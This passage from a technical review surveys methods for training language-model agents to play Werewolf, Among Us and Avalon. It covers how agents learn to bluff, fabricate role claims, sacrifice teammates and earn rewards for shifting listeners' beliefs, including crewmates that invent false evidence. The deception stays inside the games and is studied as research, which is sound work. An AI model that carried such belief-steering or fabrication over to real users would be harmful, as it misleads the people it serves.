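People won less often against the full agent, but they improved against it by 10 points on both sides. Against the agent without the selector, they improved by 12 points on one side and 10 on the other. If the 80 participants were split evenly among the test conditions, each average comes from only 50 games, so these small differences mean little. The selector seems to have made the agent harder to beat, but it did not clearly reduce how much people improved against it.

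### What emerged

Xu and colleagues report four behaviours that they call emergent: concealment, cooperation, bluffing and sacrificing a teammate. They illustrate each with the agent's private reasoning and its action.

In one example of concealment, the agent is the Seer and checks player 0, who is innocent and dies the same night. With nothing useful to report, the agent keeps its role secret and asks the others to watch for people who are too eager to accuse. In another, a Werewolf abstains from a vote because accusing someone could attract attention. In the example of cooperation, a Doctor believes a player's claim to be the Seer and protects that player at night.

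In the bluffing example, a Werewolf speaks last. Nobody has claimed to be the Seer, so the Werewolf claims the role and says that last night's check exposed player 4 as a Werewolf, though player 4 is innocent. The timing is good because the real Seer has already spoken and can't reply before the vote. In the sacrifice example, the Seer has accused the agent's fellow Werewolf and many players believe the accusation, so the agent votes against its partner to protect its own disguise.

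Only the bluff and the Seer's evasive remark are statements. The other examples are votes and a night action.

More importantly, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote every one of these options and the reasoning behind it. The selector can only change how often the agent sends a bluff that the language model has drafted. It cannot compose one itself or work out that the last speaker is safe from contradiction. With three drafts, training can at most triple the rate of bluffing in a given situation, compared with choosing among them at random. The effect over a whole game could be larger, because the agent's earlier choices lead to different situations, in which the language model writes different drafts.

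Training could therefore have taught the agent when to bluff. To show that, Xu and colleagues would have to compare how often the agent bluffs in particular situations before and after training. In their appendix, they announce a quantitative and qualitative study of the four behaviours, but they give only examples and no frequencies. The examples show that the agent sometimes bluffs, which a language model prompted to play a Werewolf might do without this training.

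Later language models bluff and sacrifice their partners without a learned selector, so neither tactic requires one. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a tournament among seven general-purpose models in a six-player version of Werewolf. When the real Seer exposed a Werewolf played by Grok 4, that Werewolf claimed to be the Seer and accused the real one. Its partner backed the claim, and the remaining villager helped them vote out the real Seer. When the village had begun to suspect its partner, a version of Kimi K2 often joined or even led the attack. These models are much stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo, so their behavior doesn't show how often the older model would have done the same.

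Researchers can count such behaviour. *WOLF*, a benchmark for deception in Werewolf, analyses individual statements and records how suspicion changes from round to round. In its games, suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60%, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor settled at 44% to 46%. Comparing the same kind of record for an agent with and without its selector would show whether training had changed what the agent says.

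### Failures

Xu and colleagues describe two recurring failures. The first is the accidental confession, in which a Werewolf reveals its private reasoning in its statement. They say this happened much less often when the agent wrote several drafts and selected one, but they give no rate.

Selection suits this problem because the agent needs only one draft without a confession. If each of the three drafts independently had a 10% chance of containing a confession, all three would contain one only 0.1% of the time. The real chance is probably higher because the drafts share most of their prompt, but a selector that recognises confessions should still avoid most of them.

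The other failure is inconsistency, especially when the agent lies. In one example, a Werewolf claims to be the Doctor on the first day, then says on the second that it has no information about the night, though a real Doctor would know whom they had protected. Xu and colleagues say that the selector learns to avoid such statements too. This should be harder than avoiding a confession, because the second statement looks fine unless the selector connects it with what the agent said the day before. The agent may also have to support a false claim for the rest of the game.

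The agent's vote can also contradict what it says. In the game with six people where the agent, as the Doctor, urged the others to vote out the real Seer, player 6 remarked that the agent was either on the Werewolf's side or just stupid. The agent then voted for player 6 instead. It may have changed its vote in response to the insult, but the selector also chooses the statement and the vote separately, and no reward depends directly on whether they match.

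Stronger models still make subtler slips of this kind. In one of Foaster's games, nobody had died in the night, and a Werewolf played by Kimi K2 publicly asked why the Werewolves had chosen Alice. Only the Werewolves and the Witch, who can save a victim, could have known that Alice was the target. When Alice pointed this out, Kimi K2 claimed to be the Witch. The claim gained it some time, until the real Witch used a poison potion to expose the lie.

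## Choosing a kind of message first, then writing it

The selector scores finished statements, nearly all of which are new to it. Another approach is to train a policy that picks a kind of message, such as an accusation, and have the language model write a message of that kind. The policy then chooses from the same few options in every game, so it can learn from less data, and researchers can use game-solving algorithms that need a fixed list of moves. Cicero's intents and the Atomic agent's 13 acts work in a similar way. Of two other Werewolf agents, one uses categories its designers listed by hand, and the other derives its categories from recorded statements.

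### A small game that depends on one belief

*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a variant with one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles move cards at night. The Robber, for example, may swap cards with another player, and then joins the new card's team. The village wins if the vote removes someone who holds a Werewolf card at the end.

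The researchers first analysed a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 start as Werewolves and player 3 is the Robber. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They looked for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which every player's strategy is the best available given their beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

Without discussion, there is an equilibrium in which the Robber (player 3) swaps cards with a random Werewolf (player 1 or 2) and then votes for that player. Players 1 and 2 vote for each other. If the Robber swaps with player 1, players 2 and 3 now hold the Werewolf cards, and they win because both vote for player 1. The Robber wins every time, and players 1 and 2 each win half the time.

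Discussion can change what players 1 and 2 believe about the night. Let α be the probability they assign to the Robber not having swapped. For α between 1/4 and 1/2, Jin and colleagues find an equilibrium of the vote in which players 1 and 2 each vote for the Robber with probability q = (1 − 2α)/(2α), and the Robber's expected payoff is 1 − q − q².

| Belief that the Robber did not swap (α) | Chance that each votes for the Robber (q) | Robber's expected result |
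|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 25% | 0.69 |
| 33% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 100% | −1.00 |

The Robber's result depends only on this belief, whatever the Robber actually did. In this model, discussion can't improve the Robber's result over the silent game, and it can make it much worse.

The analysis takes the players' beliefs as given. It doesn't show which speech would produce a belief of 50%, or why the other two players would trust a Robber who says whatever suits them. It proves that beliefs can decide the game without showing that a player can control those beliefs through messages.

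### Six tactics chosen by hand

Jin and colleagues sort messages into six tactics, which are the honest and deceptive forms of evidence, accusation and defence. An honest message agrees with what the speaker knows or believes, and a deceptive one doesn't.

GPT-4 played 120 five-player games to generate training data, choosing a tactic for each of the 15 speeches per game. It chose a deceptive tactic 75% of the time as a Werewolf, 2% as the Seer, and 23% as the Robber, who may have become a Werewolf overnight.

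The researchers trained a small network on these 1,800 choices, which took about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. The network's input is a vector encoding the discussion so far and the agent's guesses about everyone's role, and its output is a score for each tactic. Playing new games with a language model during training would have been too slow, so the researchers used conservative Q-learning, as one version of CHAI did. The reward depended only on who won.

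During a game, a language model guesses the players' roles, the network picks a tactic, and the language model writes a speech that follows it. In one example, the agent started as the Robber, swapped cards with player 4, and found that it had become a Werewolf. The network chose deceptive evidence as the tactic, so the agent claimed to be the Seer and said that player 2 was not a Werewolf. Without the network, the agent said that it had swapped with player 4, which would expose it as a Werewolf to anyone who knew player 4's original card.

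To measure the effect, the researchers gave one of the five seats to an agent running on Google's Gemini. The agents in the other four seats guessed roles but used no tactics.

| How the tested agent picks a tactic | Win rate, others on Gemini | Win rate, others on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |
| At random | 37% | 32% |
| Language model chooses | 62% | 37% |
| Trained network chooses | 70% | 50% |

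Random tactics didn't help, so any benefit comes from choosing the right one. The trained network did 24 points better on average than using no tactic, with a standard error of about 9 points because each figure comes from only 30 games. It beat the language model's own choice by an average of 10.5 points, with a similar standard error. Choosing a good tactic therefore probably helps, but it is uncertain whether the trained network chooses better than the language model does on its own.

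With Gemini players, the agent with the trained network also attracted less suspicion, receiving 1.10 votes per game compared with 1.73 for the agent without tactics. With GPT-4 players, both agents received 1.87 votes per game, so the trained agent's higher win rate there can't be due to fewer votes.

The six tactics leave a lot undecided. "Honest accusation" doesn't specify whom to accuse, so the language model makes that choice without any training for it. Jin and colleagues call the hand-made list a major limitation because it depends on the particular game, and they suggest extracting tactics automatically from game records.

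### Categories taken from recorded statements

Xu, Gu and colleagues built an agent along those lines for standard seven-player Werewolf. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), trains an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated cycles:

1. **Collect statements.** The model plays 1,000 games against itself. At each discussion turn it writes three strategically different drafts and sends one at random.
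2. **Group them.** An embedding model turns each statement into a vector. An algorithm called k-means then divides each role's vectors into k clusters, so that each vector is close to the average of its cluster.
3. **Solve a simplified game.** Votes and night actions stay as they are, but a speaker now picks a cluster instead of writing a statement. An algorithm searches for a good strategy in this game.
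4. **Retrain the model.** The solution determines which of the recorded drafts were better, and the model learns to favour those.
5. **Repeat** with the retrained model, adding one cluster per role.

The first cycle uses three clusters for Werewolves and two for each other role. The third uses five for Werewolves and four for each other role. If six players survive the first night, including both Werewolves, their discussion can take 3² × 2⁴ = 144 courses in the first simplified game and 5² × 4⁴ = 6,400 in the third. An algorithm can explore that many, but exploring all the discussions possible in free text would be infeasible.

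In the simplified game, listeners see which cluster each speaker chose but not the words. A bluff can work only if a Werewolf's false Seer report looks the same to listeners as the Seer's true report. If each role had its own recognisable clusters, every speaker would reveal their role.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The algorithm in step 3 is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which researchers developed for games with hidden information and used in the leading poker programs. It plays the game against itself over many passes. In each situation it keeps a running total for every option a, called the regret:

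Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + uₜ(a) − uₜ.

Here uₜ(a) is the player's expected result on pass t if they choose a in this situation, and uₜ is their expected result if they follow their current policy. The regret measures how much better the player would have done so far by always choosing a. It is called counterfactual because each result is weighted by the probability that chance and the other players would lead the game to this situation if the player were trying to reach it.

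On the next pass, the player chooses each option with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. The following example uses invented chances of winning and omits the weights. A Werewolf starts by choosing among three clusters with equal probability.

| Cluster | Chance of winning, pass 1 | Regret | Next probability | Chance of winning, pass 2 | Regret | Next probability |
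|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Seer report | 58% | 12 | 75% | 40% | 9.5 | 45% |
| Vague suspicion | 50% | 4 | 25% | 50% | 11.5 | 55% |
| Saying little | 30% | −16 | 0% | 45% | −13.5 | 0% |

On the first pass, the Werewolf's policy wins 46% of the time and the false report wins 58%, so its regret is 58 − 46 = 12. The Werewolf then makes false reports more often, but listeners learn to distrust Seer claims, and on the second pass the false report does worse than vague suspicion. The policy keeps shifting in this way on later passes.

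In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average policies over all passes approach a Nash equilibrium. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) extended this guarantee, up to an approximation error, to a version that estimates the regrets with a neural network instead of keeping a separate table entry for every situation. Xu, Gu and colleagues use this version, but they can still search only a few moves ahead from each point and have to sample the rest of the game. The guarantee also doesn't cover seven players in two teams whose members know different things, so it doesn't prove that the resulting policies are "near-optimal", as Xu, Gu and colleagues describe them.

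### From regrets to retraining

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It needs no separate scorer. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, training minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The bracket starts at zero and grows as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. A small β lets the model move further from where it started. LSPO uses β = 0.1.

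The prompt is the game as the speaker saw it, and the responses are the three drafts written at that point. Each draft belongs to a cluster, and which draft is preferred depends on the clusters' regrets.

The paper seems to describe that last step backwards when it says that a statement with a lower regret is preferred. In the paper's own update, an option's regret rises when it does better than the current policy, and the player then chooses it more often. In the example above, preferring lower regret after the first pass would train the Werewolf to say little, which is its worst option.

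The confusion probably comes from two meanings of "regret". *Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2023) describes the same running total as the regret for not playing an action, so a high value is a reason to play it. In everyday English, people regret what they did, so they regret a good choice less. Xu, Gu and colleagues presumably meant the everyday sense and favoured the statements that the solution favours. The agent's rising win rates also suggest this, since training on reversed labels should have made the agent play worse.

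Even with the right labels, pairs don't record how often CFR would send each kind of message. Suppose its solution is to bluff 70% of the time and say little otherwise. If the bluffing cluster has the higher regret, every pair that contains both kinds of draft favours the bluff, and the DPO formula keeps rewarding the model for making the bluff more likely relative to the other draft, even past 70%. Xu, Gu and colleagues trained for only two passes through the data at a low learning rate, which limits the drift. But a model that bluffs too often is easier to predict, and unpredictability was one of the main reasons for using a game-solving algorithm.

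Drafts from the same cluster have the same regret, so the solution gives no reason to prefer one over another. With three drafts and two clusters, at least two drafts always share a cluster.

### What the model learned to say

At first, some of the Werewolves' statements accidentally exposed their role. Over the cycles, these statements disappeared and the Werewolves began to fabricate Seer reports. In one later game, the Seer accused a Werewolf, who claimed to be the real Seer and said the accuser was the Werewolf. The Seer's statements also became more varied. Some accused a Werewolf directly, some hid the Seer's role while protecting players the Seer had cleared, and by the third cycle some asked the whole village to vote together.

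The researchers add one cluster per cycle whatever the model writes, so the growing number of clusters is not evidence of variety. The contents of the clusters are better evidence, but the paper describes them mainly through examples.

Each version of the agent played 100 games per side against the version from the third cycle.

| Cycle | Clusters (Werewolf, other roles) | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as village side | Average |
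|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 54% | 18% | 36% |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 63% | 23% | 43% |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 4 | 6, 5 | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| 5 | 7, 6 | 76% | 30% | 53% |

The third version plays itself, so its average has to be 50%. The first version scored 14 points lower, more than four times the standard error of about 3 points. Further cycles added at most 3 points, which could be due to chance.

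Some of the improvement may come from better votes and kills rather than better statements, because the agents also got better at identifying other players' roles. Between the first and third cycles, the village side's accuracy in identifying Werewolves rose from 59% to 72%, and the Werewolves' accuracy in identifying the Doctor rose from 49% to 67%.

Xu, Gu and colleagues also tested the LSPO agent from the third cycle against four other designs. The earlier selector agent came closest, winning 69% of its games as Werewolves and 25% as the village side, compared with 73% and 27% for LSPO playing itself. The average difference is 3 points, about one standard error, and the paper's error margins overlap widely, so LSPO has no clear advantage over choosing among three drafts from a fixed model. A Cicero-like agent that used the same 13 acts as Atomic did worse, winning 66% and 21%.

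Ablations give some idea of which parts matter. One ablated agent kept the solved game but not the retraining. It sampled a cluster from the solution and showed the language model recorded statements from that cluster as examples. In an earlier version of the paper, this agent won 63% of games as the Werewolves and 25% as the village side, against 70% and 30% for LSPO after one cycle. The average gap of 6 points is a little under two standard errors. Another ablation, in the published version, replaced the solved game with preferences from GPT-3.5, and the full method again did better.

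Another test varied the number of clusters in a four-player game with one Werewolf. The figures are the Werewolf's win rates.

| Clusters at the start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% | 25% |

Xu, Gu and colleagues conclude that the starting number of clusters hardly affects the final result. Their table could also mean that the number of clusters matters more than the number of retraining cycles. If each cycle added one cluster here too, agents with two clusters won 20% or 22% of games, those with three won 23% or 24%, and those with four or five won 25%, however many times the model had been retrained. The reported margins of error, 6 to 12 points, are too wide to settle this. Varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 made almost no difference to the final result.

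### Opposite statements in one cluster

Suppose a Werewolf's partner is player 3, and the Werewolf has written these two drafts:

- "I am the Seer. Last night I checked player 3, and they are a Werewolf."
- "I am the Seer. Last night I checked player 3, and they are not a Werewolf."

The first draft encourages the village to vote out the speaker's partner, while the second protects that partner. But both drafts falsely claim that the speaker is the Seer and then report on the same player, so k-means could easily put them in one cluster, and the solver would then treat them as the same move. If that move is worth more than saying little, DPO teaches the model to prefer both drafts to one that says little, even if the first would lose the game.

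Embedding models make this more likely because they respond strongly to topic and only weakly to the word "not". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar vectors. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested several models on pairs of sentences that people had rated as roughly equivalent. In about 52% of cases, the models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence. Cao did not test the embedding model that LSPO uses. But LSPO has only three to five clusters for all of a Werewolf's statements, so many different claims would share a cluster even if the model handled negation well.

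Player names cause the same problem. Five clusters can't show which of several players a speaker accuses, even though accusing player 1 and accusing player 2 may have opposite effects on the vote.

Poker researchers met related problems when they merged similar hands to make the game small enough to solve. Brown and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, because finding a good simplification requires knowing the equilibrium it is supposed to help find. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, notes that translating the solution back to the full game often produces an easily exploited strategy. LSPO partly addresses this by rebuilding its clusters after each solution, but it still groups statements by similarity of meaning rather than by their effect on listeners. Grouping them by how people vote afterwards would fit the purpose better, but measuring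 each statement's effect would take many games.

The language model limits the damage because it reads the whole conversation when it writes, so it may rarely produce the first draft in the example. DPO also does not erase what it had already learned about protecting a partner. The solver sets roughly how often the agent claims to be the Seer, while the language model chooses what the Seer supposedly saw, which may matter more.

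In return, retraining improves coverage, which a selector cannot do. Xu, Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a five-option version of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player should choose each option a fifth of the time. A selector that gets three options from its language model can only balance those three, whereas LSPO had found all five by its third cycle and played them equally. Werewolf has no fixed list of options to complete, and LSPO's lead over the selector there is too small to prove that wider coverage helps. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reject the split between deciding and wording, and train a Werewolf model directly on responses from its games, marked as desirable or unacceptable.

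## Training the language model itself to speak strategically

A selector can send only messages that its generator writes. LSPO retrains its generator, but it scores whole clusters of statements rather than individual ones. A more direct approach is to score individual messages or whole games during training and teach the language model to write more messages like the successful ones. During play, the model then writes a single message and sends it.

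### Learning from several attempts

Many of these agents use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models in mathematics. It has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, such as eight replies to one prompt or eight plays of one game.
2. Each attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
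4. It makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model plays the same game eight times and wins twice, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each win has an advantage of 1.73 and each loss −0.58. If it wins or loses all eight games, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

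Like PPO, GRPO limits the size of each update, and it usually adds a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The main difference is that GRPO replaces PPO's value function with the group's average. This saves memory, but as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

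Coverage still matters at the start of training. If the model writes a particular bluff once in a thousand drafts, the bluff will appear in about one in 125 groups of eight, and GRPO can't reward it until it appears. Unlike selection, training doesn't limit how common the bluff can become, because each success makes it more likely. The same reinforcement can also make strange language more common, which is the main reason for the KL penalty.

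### Rewarding changes in belief

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) reward a message for its effect on what listeners believe. They built a text version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. Players see only the room they are in, and crewmates see nothing while they work on a task. When someone reports a body, the survivors each speak twice in random order, using at most 20 tokens (word fragments), and then vote to eject a player. The crewmates win by ejecting the impostor or finishing their tasks.

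An outcome reward is a poor guide to what to say in these discussions, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win. The researchers therefore added two training signals. Before the discussion and after every message, they ask each living crewmate whom it would vote for and record the probabilities. This survey doesn't affect the game.

The first signal trains listening. If a crewmate gives the true impostor a probability p, the listening loss is −log p, which is 1.39 at p = 0.25 and 0.22 at p = 0.8. The second trains speaking. Let B be the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true impostor. The speaker's influence reward is

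r = B after the message − B before the message.

For example, if three crewmates assign the impostor probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% before a message and 50%, 40% and 50% after it, the speaker's reward is 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4. Only that message comes between the two surveys, so the credit goes to the right message, which a reward based on the final vote can't guarantee. When the researchers train impostors, they reverse the reward's sign.

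The researchers trained RWKV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with PPO. In the standard version of the game, untrained crewmates won less than 20% of the time. Crewmates trained with reinforcement learning on outcomes and completed tasks did much better, but they struggled to identify the impostor. Even when they started from a model that had learned to listen, they soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained with reinforcement learning alone.

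Most of that improvement came from the listening loss, which greatly raised the win rate. Adding the speaking reward had a relatively small effect. Crewmates trained without it already shared their suspicions, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that better listening improves speech indirectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training agents to listen than for rewarding them for influencing others.

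Those first tests used a fixed impostor, so the researchers then trained impostors and crewmates against each other in turn. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run. The impostors learned to talk like crewmates and accuse someone else. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

Several earlier attempts failed. When the KL penalty was too weak, the models began to output random tokens. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This convention wins nearly every game until an impostor learns to stay silent too. The researchers prevented it by freezing one crewmate so that it couldn't learn the convention.

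The trained crewmates often accused the impostor directly or reported where they had seen someone, but they also sometimes invented evidence. The speaking reward depends only on whether listeners become more suspicious of the impostor, so a false report about the impostor can receive as much reward as a true one.

### Rewarding the next reply

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) score a message by the reply it is likely to get. The title refers to an economic model in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower tends to respond. Here the leader is the current speaker and the follower is the next speaker.

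During training, a strong commercial model first writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. It also drafts the speaker's message. A smaller model, the Refiner, rewrites that draft in eight ways. A frozen language model, the Measurer, then estimates how likely each of the six replies would be after each rewrite. The reward for a rewrite u is

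R(u) = Σₖ log P(wanted replyₖ | game, u) − Σₖ log P(unwanted replyₖ | game, u),

where k runs from 1 to 3. If one rewrite makes a wanted reply twice as likely as another rewrite does, and an unwanted reply half as likely, its reward is higher by 2 · log 2, or about 1.39. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the Refiner. The Measurer knows the next player's secret role, which the speaker does not.

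In one Werewolf example, the Seer has found that player 5 is a Werewolf. In the original draft, the Seer announces this and reveals their own role. In the rewrite, the Seer keeps the role secret, points out that player 5 quietly went along with a suspicious accusation the day before, and asks player 3 for an opinion. Player 3 agrees and promises to vote for player 5.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Refiner for each game, using 4,000 speaking turns from recorded games. The reward depends only on the next reply, so training saves a lot of computation by not playing games to the end. However, the reward doesn't account for votes or the message's effect on later speakers. In play, the Refiner rewrites the message once, without using the Measurer or choosing among drafts.

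Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the Refiner by attaching it to existing agents. They ran 500 matches per game, drawing each player at random from a pool of agents. The table shows overall win rates for ReAct (the simple prompted agent) and the strongest existing agent in each game.

| Game | ReAct | ReAct with Refiner | Strongest existing agent | Same agent with Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 35.0% | 39.7% | 38.6% (LSPO) | 44.7% |
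| Avalon | 48.7% | 56.4% | 57.4% (Strategist) | 61.3% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | 43.1% | 45.1% | 48.5% (trained choice of tactic) | 51.5% |

The gains were modest but all in the same direction. They were much larger when every member of a team used the Refiner. In Werewolf, a village of ReAct agents beat ReAct Werewolves in 18% of 50 matches, while a village with the Refiner won 52%. The training mattered, because asking the commercial model to make its own message more persuasive raised the win rate only to 22%.

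Almost all of the benefit came from training the Refiner to make wanted replies more likely. A Refiner trained only to do this won 46% of games as the village, while one trained only to avoid unwanted replies won 18%, no better than playing without a Refiner. This may be because there are many ways to avoid a particular bad reply without getting a useful one.

The Refiner also changed what the next player said. Zhang, Ye and colleagues turned the actual and desired replies into vectors and measured their similarity, which rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 after. Replies on the same topic can have similar vectors even when they disagree, so this increase alone doesn't show persuasion.

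Negotiators who get better terms usually close fewer deals, but a version for bargaining improved both. As a buyer facing a simulated seller, ReAct closed 33% of deals and captured 40% of the available gains. With a Refiner, it closed 47% and captured 57%. The seller was another prompted language model, and earlier bots that did well against simulated partners often did less well with people. The rewritten messages also tended to get longer during training.

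### Win-or-lose rewards: a negative result

Influence rewards require someone to define useful influence. An outcome reward requires only the rules of the game, but the model must learn to listen, speak and vote from a single number. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that this does not reliably teach those skills.

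They trained language models with GRPO on six games of hidden roles or hidden information. The model in training controlled one player, whose role varied, and fixed language models played the others. The reward was 1 if the player's side succeeded and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, it ended about where it began. It rose from 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon, and the highest final average was about 0.63, in Secret Hitler.

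These figures come from games played during training, so some of the variation may be noise. The rise in Avalon is not clearly a failure. Still, the researchers found no steady improvement across the games.

Avalon's Assassin was an exception. The Assassin can win at the last moment by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil, so one decision can settle the game. A model that always played this role improved clearly on outcome rewards alone, while models that always played one of three other roles did not. But the Assassin model also learned to treat most of its messages as unimportant, and it began to say less, often just agreeing briefly until the final guess.

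More specific rewards had more consistent effects. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for identifying hidden teams in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. They then tested two kinds of influence reward:

- **Steering votes.** In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins with them. The model chose an innocent target and earned a reward when others voted for that player and spared the Werewolf. The share of votes on its target rose by 29 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B and 12 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2 to 6 for three other models.
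- **Winning approval.** In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, read the model's message, and voted again. The reward depended on whether the second vote went the intended way and on how many players had moved in that direction. The rate of intended results rose by 11 to 21 points for all five models.

Approval is probably easier to learn because the proposal already names the people under discussion, whereas the Minion has to choose whom to accuse and make the accusation believable.

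Finally, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues combined the rewards for reading and influence in full games, with one model playing every member of a side. They recorded wins but did not reward them directly. In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained village also played 100 games against each of nine other models and won between 72% and 96% of them, depending on the opponent.

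This success doesn't show how much the specific rewards helped. The combined reward also included points for events such as voting out an enemy, which overlap with a reward for winning because a village wins once it has voted out every Werewolf. It is also easier to train a whole side in a fixed role than one player whose role keeps changing. The researchers say that outcome rewards were unstable in preliminary runs of the full-game set-up, but they give no figures for a direct comparison.

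Evaluators who didn't know which model had played rated the trained village's games 2.5 out of 5 overall, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. They rated the trained village's play only slightly more human, at 2.0 compared with 1.6. The paper says people gave these ratings, but one of its checks implies that the language model Qwen3.7-Plus gave at least some of them.

### Win-or-lose rewards: a positive result

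A month later, He, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* that outcome rewards work well. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on Werewolf and two games about secret words, Undercover and Insider. They kept Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing.

The model first learned to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning, playing one seat alongside frozen copies of the imitation-trained model against a team played by a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. For each update, the model played 36 deals, or fixed assignments of seats and roles, eight times each. GRPO compared the eight results for each deal and gave every message in a game the same advantage. The reward was based only on the game's outcome and a penalty for replies that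 the game couldn't parse.

In the tests, the trained model controlled a whole team against Gemma-3-27B.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in training games | Wins in unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| With written strategy advice from GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 updates | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 updates | 86% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 360 games, so the improvement in the training games is far too large to be due to chance. The improvement recurred in a second run, which reached 81%, and in ten runs with half as many games per update, which averaged 75%. Models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters improved to 81% and 82%.

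The improvement in unseen games is less certain. He, Li and colleagues chose the version after 180 updates because it did best on those games, so its 54% is biased upward. The second run reached 51% early on but fell to 38% by 180 updates, slightly below the imitation-trained model's 40%. The ten smaller runs averaged 46%, and all ended above 40%. About 6 points is a better estimate of what a new run would gain than the chosen version's 14.

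### Why the two results might differ

The experiments have several differences that could explain the disagreement, and neither paper tested most of them.

| Difference | Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | He, Li and colleagues | Did either test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation first | None described | Turns from won games | No |
| Attempts that GRPO compares | The same or comparable conditions | Eight plays of an identical deal | No |
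| Other players | Fixed language models | Frozen teammates and a fixed opponent | He, Li and colleagues varied who controls the seats |
| Games | Six | Three, trained together | Zhang, Zhai and colleagues compared games |

Frozen teammates are an unlikely explanation, since the other players were fixed in both experiments. He, Li and colleagues also tried letting the model control its whole team, or both teams (self-play). All three arrangements reached about 68% in the training games within 60 updates, so outcome rewards could teach the model without frozen teammates. Whole-team training later reached 80% in the training games but stayed near 47% in the unseen ones, and self-play collapsed into endless text after about 90 updates.

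The choice of games can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments either. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues found that results varied between games, but results on Werewolf were unstable in their experiment and improved greatly in the other. However, the rules and opponents were not identical.

Identical deals should make the comparison fairer. If a group mixes roles, a player may win because their role was easy, yet get credit for whatever they said. This effect could be fairly small, though. If half the attempts were in a role that wins 75% of the time and half in one that wins 35%, the role would explain only about a sixth of the variation in reward. Most of the rest would come from luck and the behaviour of other players, which repeating the deal does not remove.

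The imitation stage seems the most plausible explanation. Before reinforcement learning began, it raised the win rate from 33% to 57% and taught the model the required format, so the later comparisons were between reasonable attempts. But He, Li and colleagues did not test this by training a model without the imitation stage.

A third experiment offers indirect support. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMAR, a method in which one model plays everyone in a conversation and learns from the result. In Werewolf, the winning side earned 1 and the losing side 0, and rewards were discounted for players eliminated early. The Werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played as them.

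OMAR uses PPO because the players in one game are not making separate attempts at the same task. It estimates an advantage for each turn, then divides the credit among the words of that turn. Like He, Li and colleagues, the researchers began with imitation, training the model on expert human games from the project in which Ye and colleagues trained a Werewolf model. They had GPT-5 check every message and withheld the reward from those that were unnatural, unreasoned or badly formatted. They stopped training when too many messages failed the check.

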